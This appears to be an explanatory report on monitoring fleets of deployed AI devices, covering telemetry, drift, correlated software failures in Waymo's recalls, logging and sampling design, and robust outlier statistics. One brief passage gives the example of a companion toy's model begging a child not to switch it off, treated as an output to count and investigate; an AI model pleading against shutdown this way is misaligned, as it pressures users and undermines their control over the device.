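# Monitoring fleets of AI devices and detecting abnormal signals across many deployed units

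## What fleet monitoring is and what makes it different from watching one machine

Fleet monitoring means watching many deployed machines through the data they send back, to find the ones that are failing and to notice when something has gone wrong with all of them together. Engineers use it for wind turbines, aircraft engines and trains. Companies that run robotaxis or sell household robots, talking toys and phones with AI models on them now have the same task with machines that also drive or talk.

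Definitions of monitoring vary in breadth. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes it as collecting and analysing runtime data to observe a system's health, detect faults and support timely mitigation. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American standards institute NIST, includes any type of measurement once a system is at least partly in operation. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure keeps up its service, how people interact with it, security, compliance, and large-scale impacts. A machine can do well in one category and badly in another, as when a robotaxi with a perfect data connection misreads a road sign.

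### The basic terms

A *fleet* is all the deployed units that one operator runs or supports, usually with shared software. A *unit* is one of those devices, such as a robotaxi, a vacuum robot in one flat, or a phone with a language model on it. The *operator* is the organisation that receives the data and can change or stop the units, whether or not it owns them. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns its vehicles and can take them off the road. A company that has sold a talking toy can't remove it from the customer's home, but it can send the toy an update or shut down the server behind it.

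*Telemetry* is data that a unit sends automatically about its state, surroundings or behaviour, such as a robotaxi's position or a home robot's battery level. A *log* is a time-stamped record of events, which may stay on the unit. For example, a phone might log each time its model runs out of memory but send the operator only a daily count. A *heartbeat* is a short message that a unit sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running and connected. A missing heartbeat is usually more informative than one that arrives, but it can have several causes. If a home robot normally sends one every five minutes but has sent none for an hour, the battery may be flat, or the owner may have changed the Wi-Fi password.

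The *baseline* is the range of values that the operator expects when nothing is wrong. An *anomaly* is a departure from the baseline, and it is not always a fault. A robotaxi that brakes hard forty times in a shift may have a failing sensor, or it may have been working near a street parade. A *cohort* is a group of units similar enough in model, software version, location or use to compare fairly. Vacuum robots draw more current on thick carpet than on tiles, so an operator who puts both in one group will suspect faults in many healthy robots.

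Writers use the word *drift* for different things. Let X be the inputs a model receives and Y the correct outputs. Then P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X), and either factor can change over time. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls a change in P(X) "feature drift" and a change in P(Y | X) "concept drift". A home robot has feature drift when rooms get darker in winter, because its camera images change but the correct label for a sock is still "sock". A scam filter on a phone has concept drift when fraudsters copy the wording of real delivery notices, because a message with that wording was once probably honest and no longer is. Both kinds of drift also have other names, and *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) lists "covariate shift" and "data drift" as equivalents of feature drift.

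An operator can test for feature drift using only the inputs, by comparing this month's with last month's. Concept drift shows up in the model's errors, and counting those requires the right answers, which a phone rarely sends back. According to *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025), a shift in the data may not make a model much worse, and detectors that look only at inputs are prone to react to harmless changes.

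### Comparison with peers, and shared software

Monitoring a single machine requires knowing what its readings should be. *A general anomaly detection framework for fleet-based condition monitoring of machines* (Hendrickx, Meert and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional method, in which an expert devises an indicator of the fault and sets a threshold in advance. Operating conditions also affect the indicator, so the expert needs either a different threshold for each condition or a way to correct for it. Supervised methods learn from data instead, but they need a large labelled history, often with examples of every type of fault. Methods that learn only what healthy behaviour looks like need a fault-free history, which is hard to guarantee when machines wear.

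A fleet offers a way around this because, if most of the machines are healthy, their current behaviour can serve as the baseline. A machine that departs from it is suspect even if nobody has seen its fault before. Hendrickx and colleagues state that this approach requires most machines to be healthy and all of them to be working under similar operating conditions and in similar surroundings. The parts of a conveyor belt or a train meet those conditions, but robotaxis spread over several cities do not. For mixed fleets, the same researchers suggest dividing the machines into comparable subsets and judging each subset separately. Rao and colleagues note that AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, so two phones with the same language model may answer the same question differently while both work properly. An operator therefore has to compare how often a given behaviour occurs over many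 answers.

Shared software breaks the assumption that most units are healthy, because a defect in a driving program affects every vehicle that runs it, while a worn bearing affects only one motor. Engineers use the term *correlated failure* when many units fail from one shared cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the American road-safety regulator on 2 July, describes a defect that could let Waymo's fifth-generation driving system enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with that system that could drive on freeways without a human driver, and Waymo estimated that 100 per cent of them had the defect. Yet the report's chronology describes only thirteen specific events, so at most thirteen vehicles, about a third of one per cent of the total, had shown the fault in them. Comparing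 the vehicles with one another would have flagged those few as abnormal and wrongly passed the rest.

The same property makes repair fast. Waymo knew what software each vehicle ran, began sending the correction on 16 June and had it on every affected vehicle by 29 June. But a correction that does not work also reaches every vehicle. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to learn whether an earlier update had stopped them from passing school buses with flashing red lights. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that most of the violations came after the date Waymo gave for completing the update. Waymo replied that it had improved the behaviour significantly and had received no citations since March.

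### Where the practice comes from

Fleet monitoring took the idea of a baseline, and later the comparison between machines, from industrial condition monitoring, in which engineers measure running machines to catch a failure before it becomes a breakdown. Crash reporting came from software. In 1951 the Whirlwind I computer displayed the contents of its memory on a screen when a program crashed, and an automatic camera photographed the screen for programmers to study the next morning. That works for one computer, but by the late 1990s Microsoft had tens of millions of installations, and its programmers could no longer sort error reports by hand. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* describes Windows Error Reporting, which the company built in 1999 to group reports that probably stem from the same bug and count them. The system collected its first million reports within eight months and eventually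 ran on about a billion computers. Rao and colleagues date the monitoring of machine-learning models in production to after 2008, by which time software developers were settling on "DevOps", the habit of building automated checks throughout development and delivery. This monitoring had to catch failures that crash reports miss, because a model can keep returning valid-looking answers while its predictions get worse. Naveed and colleagues call these silent failures. Their review also gives reason for caution about the remedies, since 45 of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool contain no formal evaluation and only nine test it in live production.

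### One unit, one cohort or the whole fleet

Anomalies in a fleet come in three patterns, and a detector built for one can miss the others completely.

Sometimes one unit differs from its peers, as when a home robot's wheel motor draws twice the current of the motors in other robots of the same model on the same kind of floor. Comparing the robot with those others at the same moment will reveal the difference, and the likely causes are local, such as wear, damage or an unusual house. One unit can also look like a widespread problem if the operator counts messages instead of machines. Microsoft once received 27,000 error reports from a single computer.

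In other cases a whole cohort differs from the rest of the fleet. Comparing units within the cohort doesn't help, because they all have the same problem, so the operator has to ask what the failing units share and how common that feature is elsewhere. Microsoft's engineers did this with a wave of crashes in a Windows component. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* reports that 96 per cent of the failing computers ran a device driver from one outside company, although well under 96 per cent of all computers did. The company then found a memory bug in its code. The paper does not give the driver's share of all computers, but if it had been 20 per cent, a computer with the driver would have been (0.96 ÷ 0.20) ÷ (0.04 ÷ 0.80) = 96 times as likely to fail in this way as one without it. Reading individual crash reports would not have led the engineers to the driver, because the crashes pointed to a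 different component.

When the whole fleet changes at once, the operator has no unaffected group to compare it with and must use the fleet's own history or an outside reference. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) similarly distinguishes local drift, which is confined to one region of the data, from global drift, which affects all regions equally. The cause of a fleet-wide change may be an update or a change in the world. In February 2007, Windows error reports caused by malware called Renos rose from zero to almost 1.2 million a day, then fell below 100,000 a day within three days of Microsoft's countermeasure. A spike that large is easy to notice, but a slow decline in the quality of a model's answers on every phone would not produce one.

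Early evidence can suggest the wrong pattern. All six April events in Waymo's filing happened in Phoenix, which could have pointed to a fault in the local map or in how the vehicles handled local signs. But in May, seven vehicles did much the same in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### What counts as a distress signal

People who work with AI devices use "distress signal" for at least three things. One is a unit's request for human help. For example, Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. This is part of *remote assistance*, in which people at a distance answer a unit's questions or guide it. A unit that asks for help may be working as designed, so a single request is weak evidence of a fault. The rate of requests across the fleet is more informative. Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the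 rate jumped during a San Francisco blackout. Requests also compete for the same staff. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith warned that stopped robotaxis may block one another, and that clearing them is hard for a company that handles each vehicle as independent.

Involuntary signs of malfunction, such as a rising temperature, repeated restarts or a missing heartbeat, differ from requests for help because the operator has to infer the problem from them. Requests for help cover only the problems that the unit's own software detects. The Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs because they did not recognise them, and a vehicle that does not detect a closure will not request help with it.

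Distress-like language is text or speech from a model that resembles an expression of suffering, such as a companion toy begging a child not to switch it off. For monitoring, operators can treat it as an output to count and investigate. It may come from a role-play the user began, training data, or a software fault. Operators cannot tell from the words alone which of these caused it, or whether the model feels anything.

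The distress of the person using the device is separate from all of these. Someone may tell a phone's model that they want to die, or a passenger may press the help button in a robotaxi that is working properly. These messages come through the device, but they concern a person who needs help, so they don't belong in an engineer's repair queue. The user's distress is easy to confuse with signals from the device because conversational models tend to echo the tone of the person they answer. A monitor that searches transcripts for despairing phrases therefore has to record whether the user or the model produced each one.

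### From the sensor to a human decision

A sensor in a home robot may measure the current in the left wheel motor a thousand times a second. This is far more data than the operator wants to receive, so software on the robot reduces it to an hourly average and maximum and attaches the software version and floor type. The operator's server compares these values with those from robots of the same model on similar floors. It also has to check whether the whole group has changed since last week, because if an update made every robot push harder, comparing the robots with each other would not reveal it. A threshold then determines whether staff investigate a difference. If it is too low, they spend too much time on false alarms, and if it is too high, they learn of faults from customers. No instrument measures how worrying a sentence is, so if the robot also talks, its language needs a separate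 test.

An engineer who receives the alarm checks the log for a cause and chooses a response, such as telling the owner about hair round the axle, replacing the motor, or withdrawing an update if many robots have the same problem. Anyone who can forge the readings could trigger or prevent that response. The readings also show when a household runs its robot, which is information about the people who live there. A regulator may one day want to see the readings too.

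Naveed and colleagues found that observation and detection were largely automated, but that setting up the monitor, investigating and responding still depended heavily on staff. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops said it was "unclear" what the plan is after someone detects an anomaly.

Waymo's July filing with NHTSA shows how long people can take to decide on a response, even where a plan exists. The first event it lists happened on 11 April 2026, and five more followed on 19 April. A safety committee began to meet on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until mitigations were in place. Seven events occurred on 18 May, and the committee met the next day and imposed restrictions again. A higher board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June, 58 days after the first event. Sending the new software to every vehicle took 13 days.

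The same problem, or a very similar one, returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed a new recall, which Rivers says appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that these incidents involved no collisions or injuries and that Waymo was still working on the remedy.

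## Choosing what each unit reports and records

An operator decides what its units report before it knows which faults they will develop, and it can't recover a measurement that no unit took. Research offers little help with this choice for robots, toys and phones. Of the 94 sources on production monitoring that Naveed and colleagues reviewed in 2026, only one dealt with edge devices, which run a model on the device itself rather than in a data centre. Robot software documentation gives more detailed advice, as do practical guides such as Applied EE's *Fleet Monitoring*, which covers connected devices with far less memory than a robotaxi.

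### Signals about the machine

Heartbeats use few resources and reveal units that have stopped or lost their connection. The operator's server records the time of each unit's last message and marks the unit offline if no other arrives within a grace window. Applied EE's guide suggests a window of two to three times the heartbeat interval, so with a heartbeat every five minutes, the operator learns of a dead unit within about fifteen minutes. Shorter intervals reveal failures sooner but use more power. In the guide's example, a cellular modem draws 200 mA for three seconds to send each message. At one message a minute, this averages 10 mA, which would empty a 6,000 mAh battery in 25 days even if the device did nothing else.

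A heartbeat shows only that the part of the unit that sends it is still working. Applied EE describes dashboards that show every device online although sensor readings have stopped updating, because the main application has hung and the monitoring program has not. A home robot's heartbeat should therefore include a count of work done, such as camera frames processed. It should also include the time since the last start and a running count of restarts. If a robot last started four minutes ago, its owner may have just switched it on, or it may be crashing every four minutes, and the restart count helps distinguish the two.

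Readings of temperature, battery voltage, free memory and motor current reveal wear and overload, often before the unit fails. Applied EE estimates that a battery measured at rest appears to have 10 to 20 per cent more capacity left than it has, and advises measuring it while the radio is transmitting. Averages can hide short faults. If a wheel motor stalls for half a second at ten times its normal current, the hourly average rises by about an eighth of one per cent, while the hourly maximum rises to ten times its usual value. None of these readings reveals a model's silent failures, because processor and memory use can stay normal during them, as Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026).

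An operator needs each unit's software version, as well as its symptoms, to tell whether a rise in crashes began with an update. A robotaxi's driving model, map and settings can change separately, so each needs its own version number. Applied EE advises putting the version in every message, because the operator's central list goes out of date whenever a unit updates and the list does not. Operators can tell from the version number which correction a unit has installed, but they need other data to tell whether the correction works.

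### Signals about the model and its surroundings

A unit can summarise what its model receives without sending the inputs themselves. A home robot might report the average brightness of its camera images and the share that are blurred, while a talking toy might report how loud the room is. These statistics can reveal a dirty lens, a failing microphone or a move to a darker flat. They miss concept drift and can miss small but important objects, since a cable on the floor barely alters the average brightness of an image. Naveed and colleagues found that feature drift was among the properties their sources monitored most often, but only two of the 94 sources monitored concept drift.

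Many models attach a confidence score to each output, such as 0.93 that an object is a sock. Falling scores across a fleet suggest unfamiliar inputs. However, the score comes from the same model that may be making the mistake, so an alarm for low confidence will miss every error the model makes with high confidence. If a model is well calibrated, about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, but an operator needs the correct answers to check the calibration.

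Requests for help reveal difficulties that the unit's software has detected, and their rate depends partly on how much doubt the software is set to tolerate before asking a person. If an update raises that threshold in a robotaxi, requests will fall even if the driving has not improved. A useful record of each request includes the reason for it, how long the unit waited and what the person decided. If staff answer "carry on" to nearly every request of one kind, the software is probably asking too readily.

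A safety stop is an automatic halt after a unit detects a possible collision or an internal fault. Stops can reveal near misses and oversensitive sensors, but a robot does not stop for an obstacle it has failed to detect, so a low count may mean either that the robot is working well or that its sensor is missing obstacles. Units should also report their operating hours or distance travelled with the count, because a robot that runs all day will stop more often than one that runs for twenty minutes.

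Units that exchange messages, such as warehouse robots with a shared map, can pass faults to one another. Engineers can use counts of messages between units to find a robot that is flooding the network or contacting machines it has no reason to contact. If each map change carries an identifier, they can also trace a wrong entry back to the robot that made it. Message counts don't detect a false message of ordinary size or interference that involves no messages, such as the stopped robotaxis Smith described, which blocked one another.

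### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Before release, developers measure accuracy by comparing a model's outputs with answers that people have checked. After release, they no longer have most of those answers. Nobody checks, for instance, whether each object that a home robot identified as a sock was one. Naveed and colleagues report that correct labels may come late, never come, or disappear because someone acted to prevent the error. The last problem is familiar with machines that move. For example, if a safety driver takes the wheel as a test vehicle approaches a closed lane, nobody learns whether the vehicle would have stopped by itself.

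Operators therefore use indirect signs of a model's performance. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes using changes in the model's inputs and predictions for this purpose. If home robots used to identify 5 per cent of objects as cables and now identify 20 per cent, the cause could be a change in the model or in the homes.

Human corrections and overrides are closer to real labels, because they tie a particular output to a person's judgement. A phone user may retype a word the model transcribed wrongly, or an owner may lift a stuck robot off a rug. These signals miss errors that people do not notice or have learned to put up with. They also include cases where the unit did nothing wrong, such as an owner picking up the robot because guests are coming.

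Suppose a phone's model makes 100 errors in 10,000 answers. Users correct 20 of the errors and also change 0.5 per cent of the correct answers, about 50, because they prefer different wording. The operator sees about 70 corrections, fewer than a third of which fix real errors, and does not see the other 80 errors. If users tire of correcting the model and fix only 10 errors, the number of corrections falls to about 60 even though the model is no better.

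Staff can test such a substitute by checking a sample of cases by hand. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues recommend including cases that the monitor did not flag, since checking only flagged cases would not reveal what it misses. If staff check 500 randomly chosen unflagged answers and find 10 wrong, the error rate among unflagged answers is probably between 1 and 4 per cent. This is a useful estimate from reading only 500 answers, but it requires staff to see users' data.

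### Three tiers of detail

Data volume limits what a fleet can send. If 10,000 units each send 1 KB a minute, the operator receives 14.4 GB a day. Continuous video from each unit at a modest 2 Mb/s comes to 216 TB a day, 15,000 times as much. Full sensor data is larger still, at more than 1 TB an hour according to *What is Robotics Observability Scaling ROS from Prototype to Production*, a 2023 ROSCon talk. Such volumes come from hardware like that of the reference robot in *The Robot Data Factory* (2026), which has seven image and depth streams, a 128-channel laser scanner and an arm that exchanges data 1,000 times a second.

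| What each unit sends | One unit, per day | 10,000 units, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Counters, 1 KB a minute | 1.44 MB | 14.4 GB |
| Five six-second video clips at 2 Mb/s | 7.5 MB | 75 GB |
| Continuous video at 2 Mb/s | 21.6 GB | 216 TB |
| Full sensor data at 1 TB an hour, for eight hours | 8 TB | 80 PB |

In a tiered design, each unit sends small counters all the time, sends detailed recordings of short periods around an event, and keeps full recordings until someone asks for them.

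Counters that every unit reports constantly let the operator compare all units, including healthy ones. They also expose less of a household than video does. But a counter measures only what someone chose in advance to count, and it rarely explains a fault. Even counters can be expensive over a mobile network. A 200-byte heartbeat every minute adds up to about 105 MB a year, which costs $52.56 per unit at the 50 cents per megabyte that Applied EE's guide assumes, or $2.6 million for 50,000 units. The guide's own total is about a twelfth of this because it gives a month's data as a year's. It suggests limiting monitoring to 5 per cent of a device's processor time and 10 per cent of its bandwidth.

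Event-triggered recording supplies the detail that counters lack. The unit keeps the last few seconds of data in memory, continually overwriting the oldest, and saves them when something goes wrong. ROS, open-source software for building robots, documents such a buffer in *Class CircularMessageCache*. This buffer writes nothing to disk until another program requests a save, then writes everything it holds at once. With the default settings in selfpatch's *Configuring Snapshot Capture*, a ROS recording covers the five seconds before the software confirms a fault and the one second after. The fault may have begun some time before that. If the software takes eight seconds to confirm that a motor has jammed, the buffer no longer holds the start of the jam. A longer buffer would keep the start but use more memory.

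The main objection to event-triggered recording is that it misses events that don't set off the trigger. A robot that runs over a cable without detecting it records nothing unusual. Most clips also show abnormal moments, so engineers need some random clips to learn what normal operation looks like. A burst of faults can also overload the recorder. *YERP + rosbag2 snapshot*, a proposal on a ROS forum, would discard evidence when the queue is full, to avoid slowing the robot's model. This is sensible, but the recorder should count what it discards. Clips with full sensor data would also take up a lot of storage. At 1 TB an hour, five six-second clips a day from every unit would come to 83 TB.

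Full recordings let engineers investigate questions that nobody foresaw, and the ROSCon talk describes full-resolution data as often necessary for debugging. But a recording may be overwritten before anyone needs it. At 1 TB an hour, a 2 TB disk holds two hours. The first event in Waymo's July filing came eight days before the next, so a vehicle that kept only two hours would have overwritten its recording of the first long before a pattern appeared, unless a trigger had saved it. Sending one hour of such data over a 20 Mb/s home connection also takes more than four and a half days. For sites with weak connections, the software company Foxglove offers local storage that holds recordings before forwarding them. An operator can also set one suspect unit to record more detailed logs from that point on. Applied EE recommends that the unit return to normal logging after two hours, so that a forgotten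 request does not fill its memory.

It is harder to establish how many robot fleets have all this in place. Microsoft's *Fleet Intelligence* documents a program on each robot that collects health data and model measurements, a messaging system that sends them to the cloud, and fleet-wide dashboards and drift detection. But White (2026) found no Python code in this part of Microsoft's project and called it "mostly unimplemented" in *Physical AI Toolchain*, a draft proposal for reorganising the project.

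### What makes a log usable

Every record needs an identifier for the unit that produced it, and the identifier has to survive a factory reset or a replaced circuit board. Otherwise one faulty robot will look like several robots with one fault each. (Proving that the record really came from that unit requires a digital signature.)

Timestamps are harder to get right. The logging program in *A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree GO1* (2026), written for a four-legged robot, records when the receiving computer detected each packet, so its timestamps include network delays. A unit's own clock can have much larger errors. Applied EE warns that a database will accept a reading dated January 1970 without an error. Using the server's arrival time avoids absurd dates but loses the time of the event, which matters when a unit sends its records hours later. Keeping both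 times lets engineers estimate the difference. Small errors matter for moving machines. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in two seconds, and clocks two seconds apart can reverse the recorded order in which two robotaxis braked.

A recording also needs to include the software versions and settings in use at the time. The ROSCon talk recommends storing these in the same file as the sensor data and text messages, so that an engineer can reproduce the robot's internal state without searching for information elsewhere.

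How long to keep each kind of record depends mostly on its size and sensitivity, although the law may set a minimum. A year of the counters in the example takes up 5.3 TB, which is small enough to keep for comparing one winter with the next, while a year of continuous video would take up 79 PB. Cleaned data should not replace the original, because the physically implausible values removed in cleaning may be the most useful ones to an engineer looking for a failing position sensor. The project behind *Autonomous mobile robot operations logistics* (2026) removed such values from its records of a mobile robot but kept the original records separately.

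The log also has to show when data is missing. Microsoft's sample recording configuration for a robot arm gives a warning after a gap of more than 100 milliseconds, which is ten readings for joints measured 100 times a second. Numbering the messages lets the receiver count those that never arrived. Repeated data can hide a gap. The Unitree program checks for new data 500 times a second, but the robot sends only about 50 packets a second, so roughly nine checks in ten return a state the program has already read. The program records a state only when the packet count has risen, because otherwise a lost connection could look like a robot standing still. It also saves its records to disk about every ten seconds, which limits the loss if it crashes, but the records it can lose are those from just before the crash.

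### What silence can mean

When a unit stops reporting, it may be dead, it may have lost its connection, or its owner may have turned reporting off. In the last messages before the gap, a falling battery voltage suggests a flat battery, and a weakening radio signal suggests a lost link, especially if other units nearby went quiet at the same time. Applied EE recommends that units send an explicit offline message before a planned shutdown, and that they store recent heartbeats while disconnected and send them after reconnecting. The stored heartbeats show that the unit was running all along, but the operator doesn't receive them until the connection returns.

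When an owner opts out of reporting, the server should record that choice. Otherwise staff may look for a fault in a healthy unit. After an opt-out, the operator can no longer assume that the remaining units represent the fleet, because people who opt out may use their devices differently.

Inactivity can be just as ambiguous when the connection is good. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) followed 96 robots. Outside the lunch break, an average of 65 were carrying out actions at any one time and 31 were not, yet the whole run contained only 30 fault incidents. The blank intervals in the record include pauses to reset the robots' surroundings and breaks for their human operators, so an alarm for every robot that stopped moving would have been wrong most of the time.

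Recording only changes saves space but makes gaps in the record ambiguous. The mobile-robot project checked the robot's state once a second and stored it only if something had changed. A long gap could then mean a steady state or a failed check, and a stop that began and ended between two checks would leave no record. Applied EE suggests adding an hourly heartbeat to this kind of reporting, which shows whether the unit is online but does not recover the missed stop.

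Silent units also distort averages. If 200 robots overheat and shut down, the average reported temperature may fall because those robots are no longer included. The operator has to count both the units it expected to report and those that did.

### How sampling loses rare events

For fleets of more than 50,000 devices, Applied EE suggests choosing 1 to 5 per cent at random each day for detailed logging. This works well for common conditions. If a problem affects a tenth of a fleet of 10,000, a sample of 200 units can estimate that share to within about four percentage points.

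Keeping detailed logs from only a random sample of units works badly for rare events. Waymo's July filing described thirteen such events. If an operator logged a random 2 per cent of its units each day, and each event involved a different unit, the chance of having a detailed log of at least one of the thirteen would be 1 − 0.98¹³, or about 23 per cent.

The usual remedy is to sample ordinary records and keep all the serious ones. Applied EE proposes a limit, such as 50 log messages every five minutes, with critical errors sent first. An operator that samples this way has to record the sampling rates, because if it keeps every safety stop but only 1 per cent of uneventful minutes, stops will seem about a hundred times as common in the archive as they were on the road. Sampling can also lose serious events, because the unit's own software decides which records are serious. A vehicle that misses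 a closure sign will file the event as ordinary driving, and a 1 per cent sample will then have a 99 per cent chance of discarding the recording.

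## Finding a unit that differs from its peers

Once reports reach the operator's server, software can compare each unit with its peers. It needs a rule for how big a difference justifies an investigation, and the most familiar rule works badly in small groups.

### One number from ten units

Suppose ten robotaxis of the same model work the same streets for a day and request help 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 3, 2, 4, 3 and 19 times. The last vehicle is an obvious outlier. The usual way to detect outliers automatically is the z-score, a unit's distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation. Here the mean is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 5.15, so the last vehicle scores (19 − 4.5) ÷ 5.15 = 2.8. Many monitors flag only scores above 3, so they would miss this vehicle.

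The vehicle goes undetected because its own 19 requests are included in the mean and standard deviation. Without them, the mean would be 2.9 and the standard deviation 0.8. Even a far worse vehicle would go undetected. If nine vehicles made no requests and the tenth made x, the mean would be x/10 and the standard deviation x/√10, so the tenth would score 0.9x ÷ (x/√10) = 2.85 for any x. For n units, the maximum score is (n − 1)/√n, which exceeds 3 only when n is at least 11. Two faulty units also lower each other's scores, so if two of the ten vehicles are equally extreme, neither can score above 1.90.

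One vehicle has much less influence on the median than on the mean. The median number of requests is 3, and the ten vehicles' distances from it are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 16. The median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 1. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. The last vehicle scores 16 ÷ 1.4826 = 10.8, far above any reasonable threshold. If it had made 190 requests instead of 19, the median and the median absolute deviation would have been the same.

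This robust score is undefined if more than half the units report the same value, because its divisor, the median absolute deviation, is then zero. That happens often with rare events such as safety stops, because most units have none on a given day. To avoid this, the operator can count events over a longer period or set a minimum for the divisor.

A high score also doesn't prove a fault, because the unit may have logged more hours than its peers. If the first nine vehicles each drove for ten hours and the tenth logged 66, perhaps because its counter did not reset for a week, the tenth made about 0.29 requests an hour, the same as the average for the others.

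### Comparing whole signals

A half-second recording of a motor's current may contain thousands of readings, and a fault can alter the shape of the curve while barely changing its average. Hendrickx and colleagues designed their framework for such signals. It normalises the signals, compares every pair of machines, groups similar machines into clusters, and scores each machine by the size of its cluster.

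Normalising puts the signals on a common scale. The simplest method subtracts the lowest reading and divides by the range, so every signal runs from 0 to 1. A single extreme reading would squash the rest of the signal, so for noisy data the researchers instead subtract the median and divide by the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Both methods discard the signal's original size, so a motor that draws twice the normal current in the same pattern will look like its peers afterwards.

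To compare two signals X and Y of n readings each, the operator can use the Euclidean distance:

s(X, Y) = √{[x(1) − y(1)]² + [x(2) − y(2)]² + … + [x(n) − y(n)]²}

This works only if the signals line up in time. Take X = 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and Y = 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0. They contain the same bump, one step apart, yet the Euclidean distance between them is 2. Dynamic time warping allows one signal to stretch against the other before measuring the distance:

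s(X, Y) = the minimum, over all permitted paths, of √{Σ [x(aₖ) − y(bₖ)]²}, with k running from 1 to L

A path is a list of L pairs of positions, from (a₁, b₁) to (a_L, b_L). It starts at the beginning of both signals and finishes at the end of both, and each step moves forward by one place in X, in Y or in both. In the example, the best path matches the first two zeros of X with the first zero of Y, then 1 with 1, 2 with 2 and 1 with 1, then the last zero of X with the last two zeros of Y. The two values in every pair are equal, so the distance is 0.

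Warping can hide a fault by stretching a faulty waveform until it resembles a healthy one, as Hendrickx and colleagues found with motor currents. They therefore measured how much stretching a match required by counting the steps that moved forward in only one signal and dividing by the length of the path, which gives 2/7, or 0.29, in the example. Matching a healthy motor to a faulty one took much more warping than matching two healthy ones. They also let the path skip up to half a cycle at either end, so that identical waves would not seem different just because the recordings began at different moments.

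The clustering starts with each machine in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two nearest clusters until only one is left. To decide whether to split that cluster, the software calculates the correlation, across all pairs of machines, between their original distance and the distance at which merging first put them in the same cluster. A correlation near 1 suggests that the cluster contains separate groups. If the correlation is above a chosen threshold, the software undoes the last merge and repeats the test on each part.

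A machine's anomaly score is the share of the fleet outside its cluster. Hendrickx and colleagues treated a score above two-thirds as abnormal in their experiments.

The ten robotaxis can serve as a test, with the difference in requests as the distance between two vehicles. The correlation for all ten is 0.997, so the software separates the vehicle with 19 requests from the rest. The correlation for the remaining nine is 0.84. With a threshold of 0.9, they stay together and score 0.1 each, while the separated vehicle scores 0.9. With a threshold of 0.8, the software would split the nine into separate clusters for the vehicles with two, three and four requests. These clusters score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 respectively, so it would also flag the three vehicles with two requests and the two with four.

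### The drivetrain experiments

Hendrickx and colleagues tested the framework on ten electrical drivetrains, each with a 3 kW motor turning a second motor that provided the load. They put a 3-ohm resistor between the controller and the motor in two of the drivetrains to imitate a voltage unbalance, a supply fault that makes motors overheat and wear out early. They measured one phase of the current 25,600 times a second and divided the recording into half-second windows. The software flagged a machine as faulty only after five abnormal windows in a row.

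For comparison, they used a standard indicator of this fault, the strength of the current's third harmonic (the part that oscillates at three times the basic frequency). Under this benchmark, a machine counted as faulty if its third harmonic was more than a set number of standard deviations from the fleet's mean. The table shows recall, the share of faulty cases that a method caught, and the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that were correct. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a perfect method scores 1.

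| Operating condition | Recall, waveform comparison | F1, waveform comparison | Best F1, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 820 rpm, loaded | 86% | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 820 rpm, no load | 86% | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 1,500 rpm, loaded | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 rpm, no load | 82% | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Speeding up to 1,200 rpm, loaded | 85% | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Speeding up to 1,200 rpm, no load | 64% | 0.78 | 0.54 |

The waveform results all use a clustering threshold of 0.9, at which the method raised no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.5, nearly four-fifths of its alarms at 820 rpm under load were false. Recall never rose much above 86 per cent, probably because the method could not declare a machine faulty before its fifth window.

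Much of the improvement came from the clustering. In another version of the test, the researchers gave the framework only the third harmonic, the same input the benchmark used, and it still reached 0.92 at 820 rpm under load. Hendrickx and colleagues write that the benchmark scored higher than this version while the machines were speeding up, but in their tables the framework scored 0.85 under load and the benchmark 0.59.

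Some of the benchmark's figures are also doubtful. In a group of ten machines, none can be more than three standard deviations from the mean of all ten, even with the slightly smaller standard deviation that some software uses. Yet the researchers report that the benchmark caught 60 per cent of faults at 820 rpm under load with the limit set at four standard deviations. Either they calculated the mean and standard deviation from more than the ten current readings, or those figures are wrong. They also did not test a median-based rule, which would have been a stronger competitor.

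The choice of sensor also mattered. When the researchers used vibration data to look for the same fault, the framework's best F1 score at 820 rpm was 0.89 under load but 0.28 without load, because an unloaded motor vibrates less.

### How far the assumptions hold

The drivetrain experiments give some evidence on two of the framework's three assumptions, that most machines are healthy and that they operate in similar ways.

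At most two of the ten machines were faulty at once, so healthy machines were always the majority. Under the scoring rule, four machines with the same fault would form a cluster with a score of 0.6, below the two-thirds limit, and the software would miss them. If seven had the fault, they would score 0.3 and the three healthy machines would score 0.7, so the software would flag the healthy ones. If all ten had it, there would be no outlier to flag.

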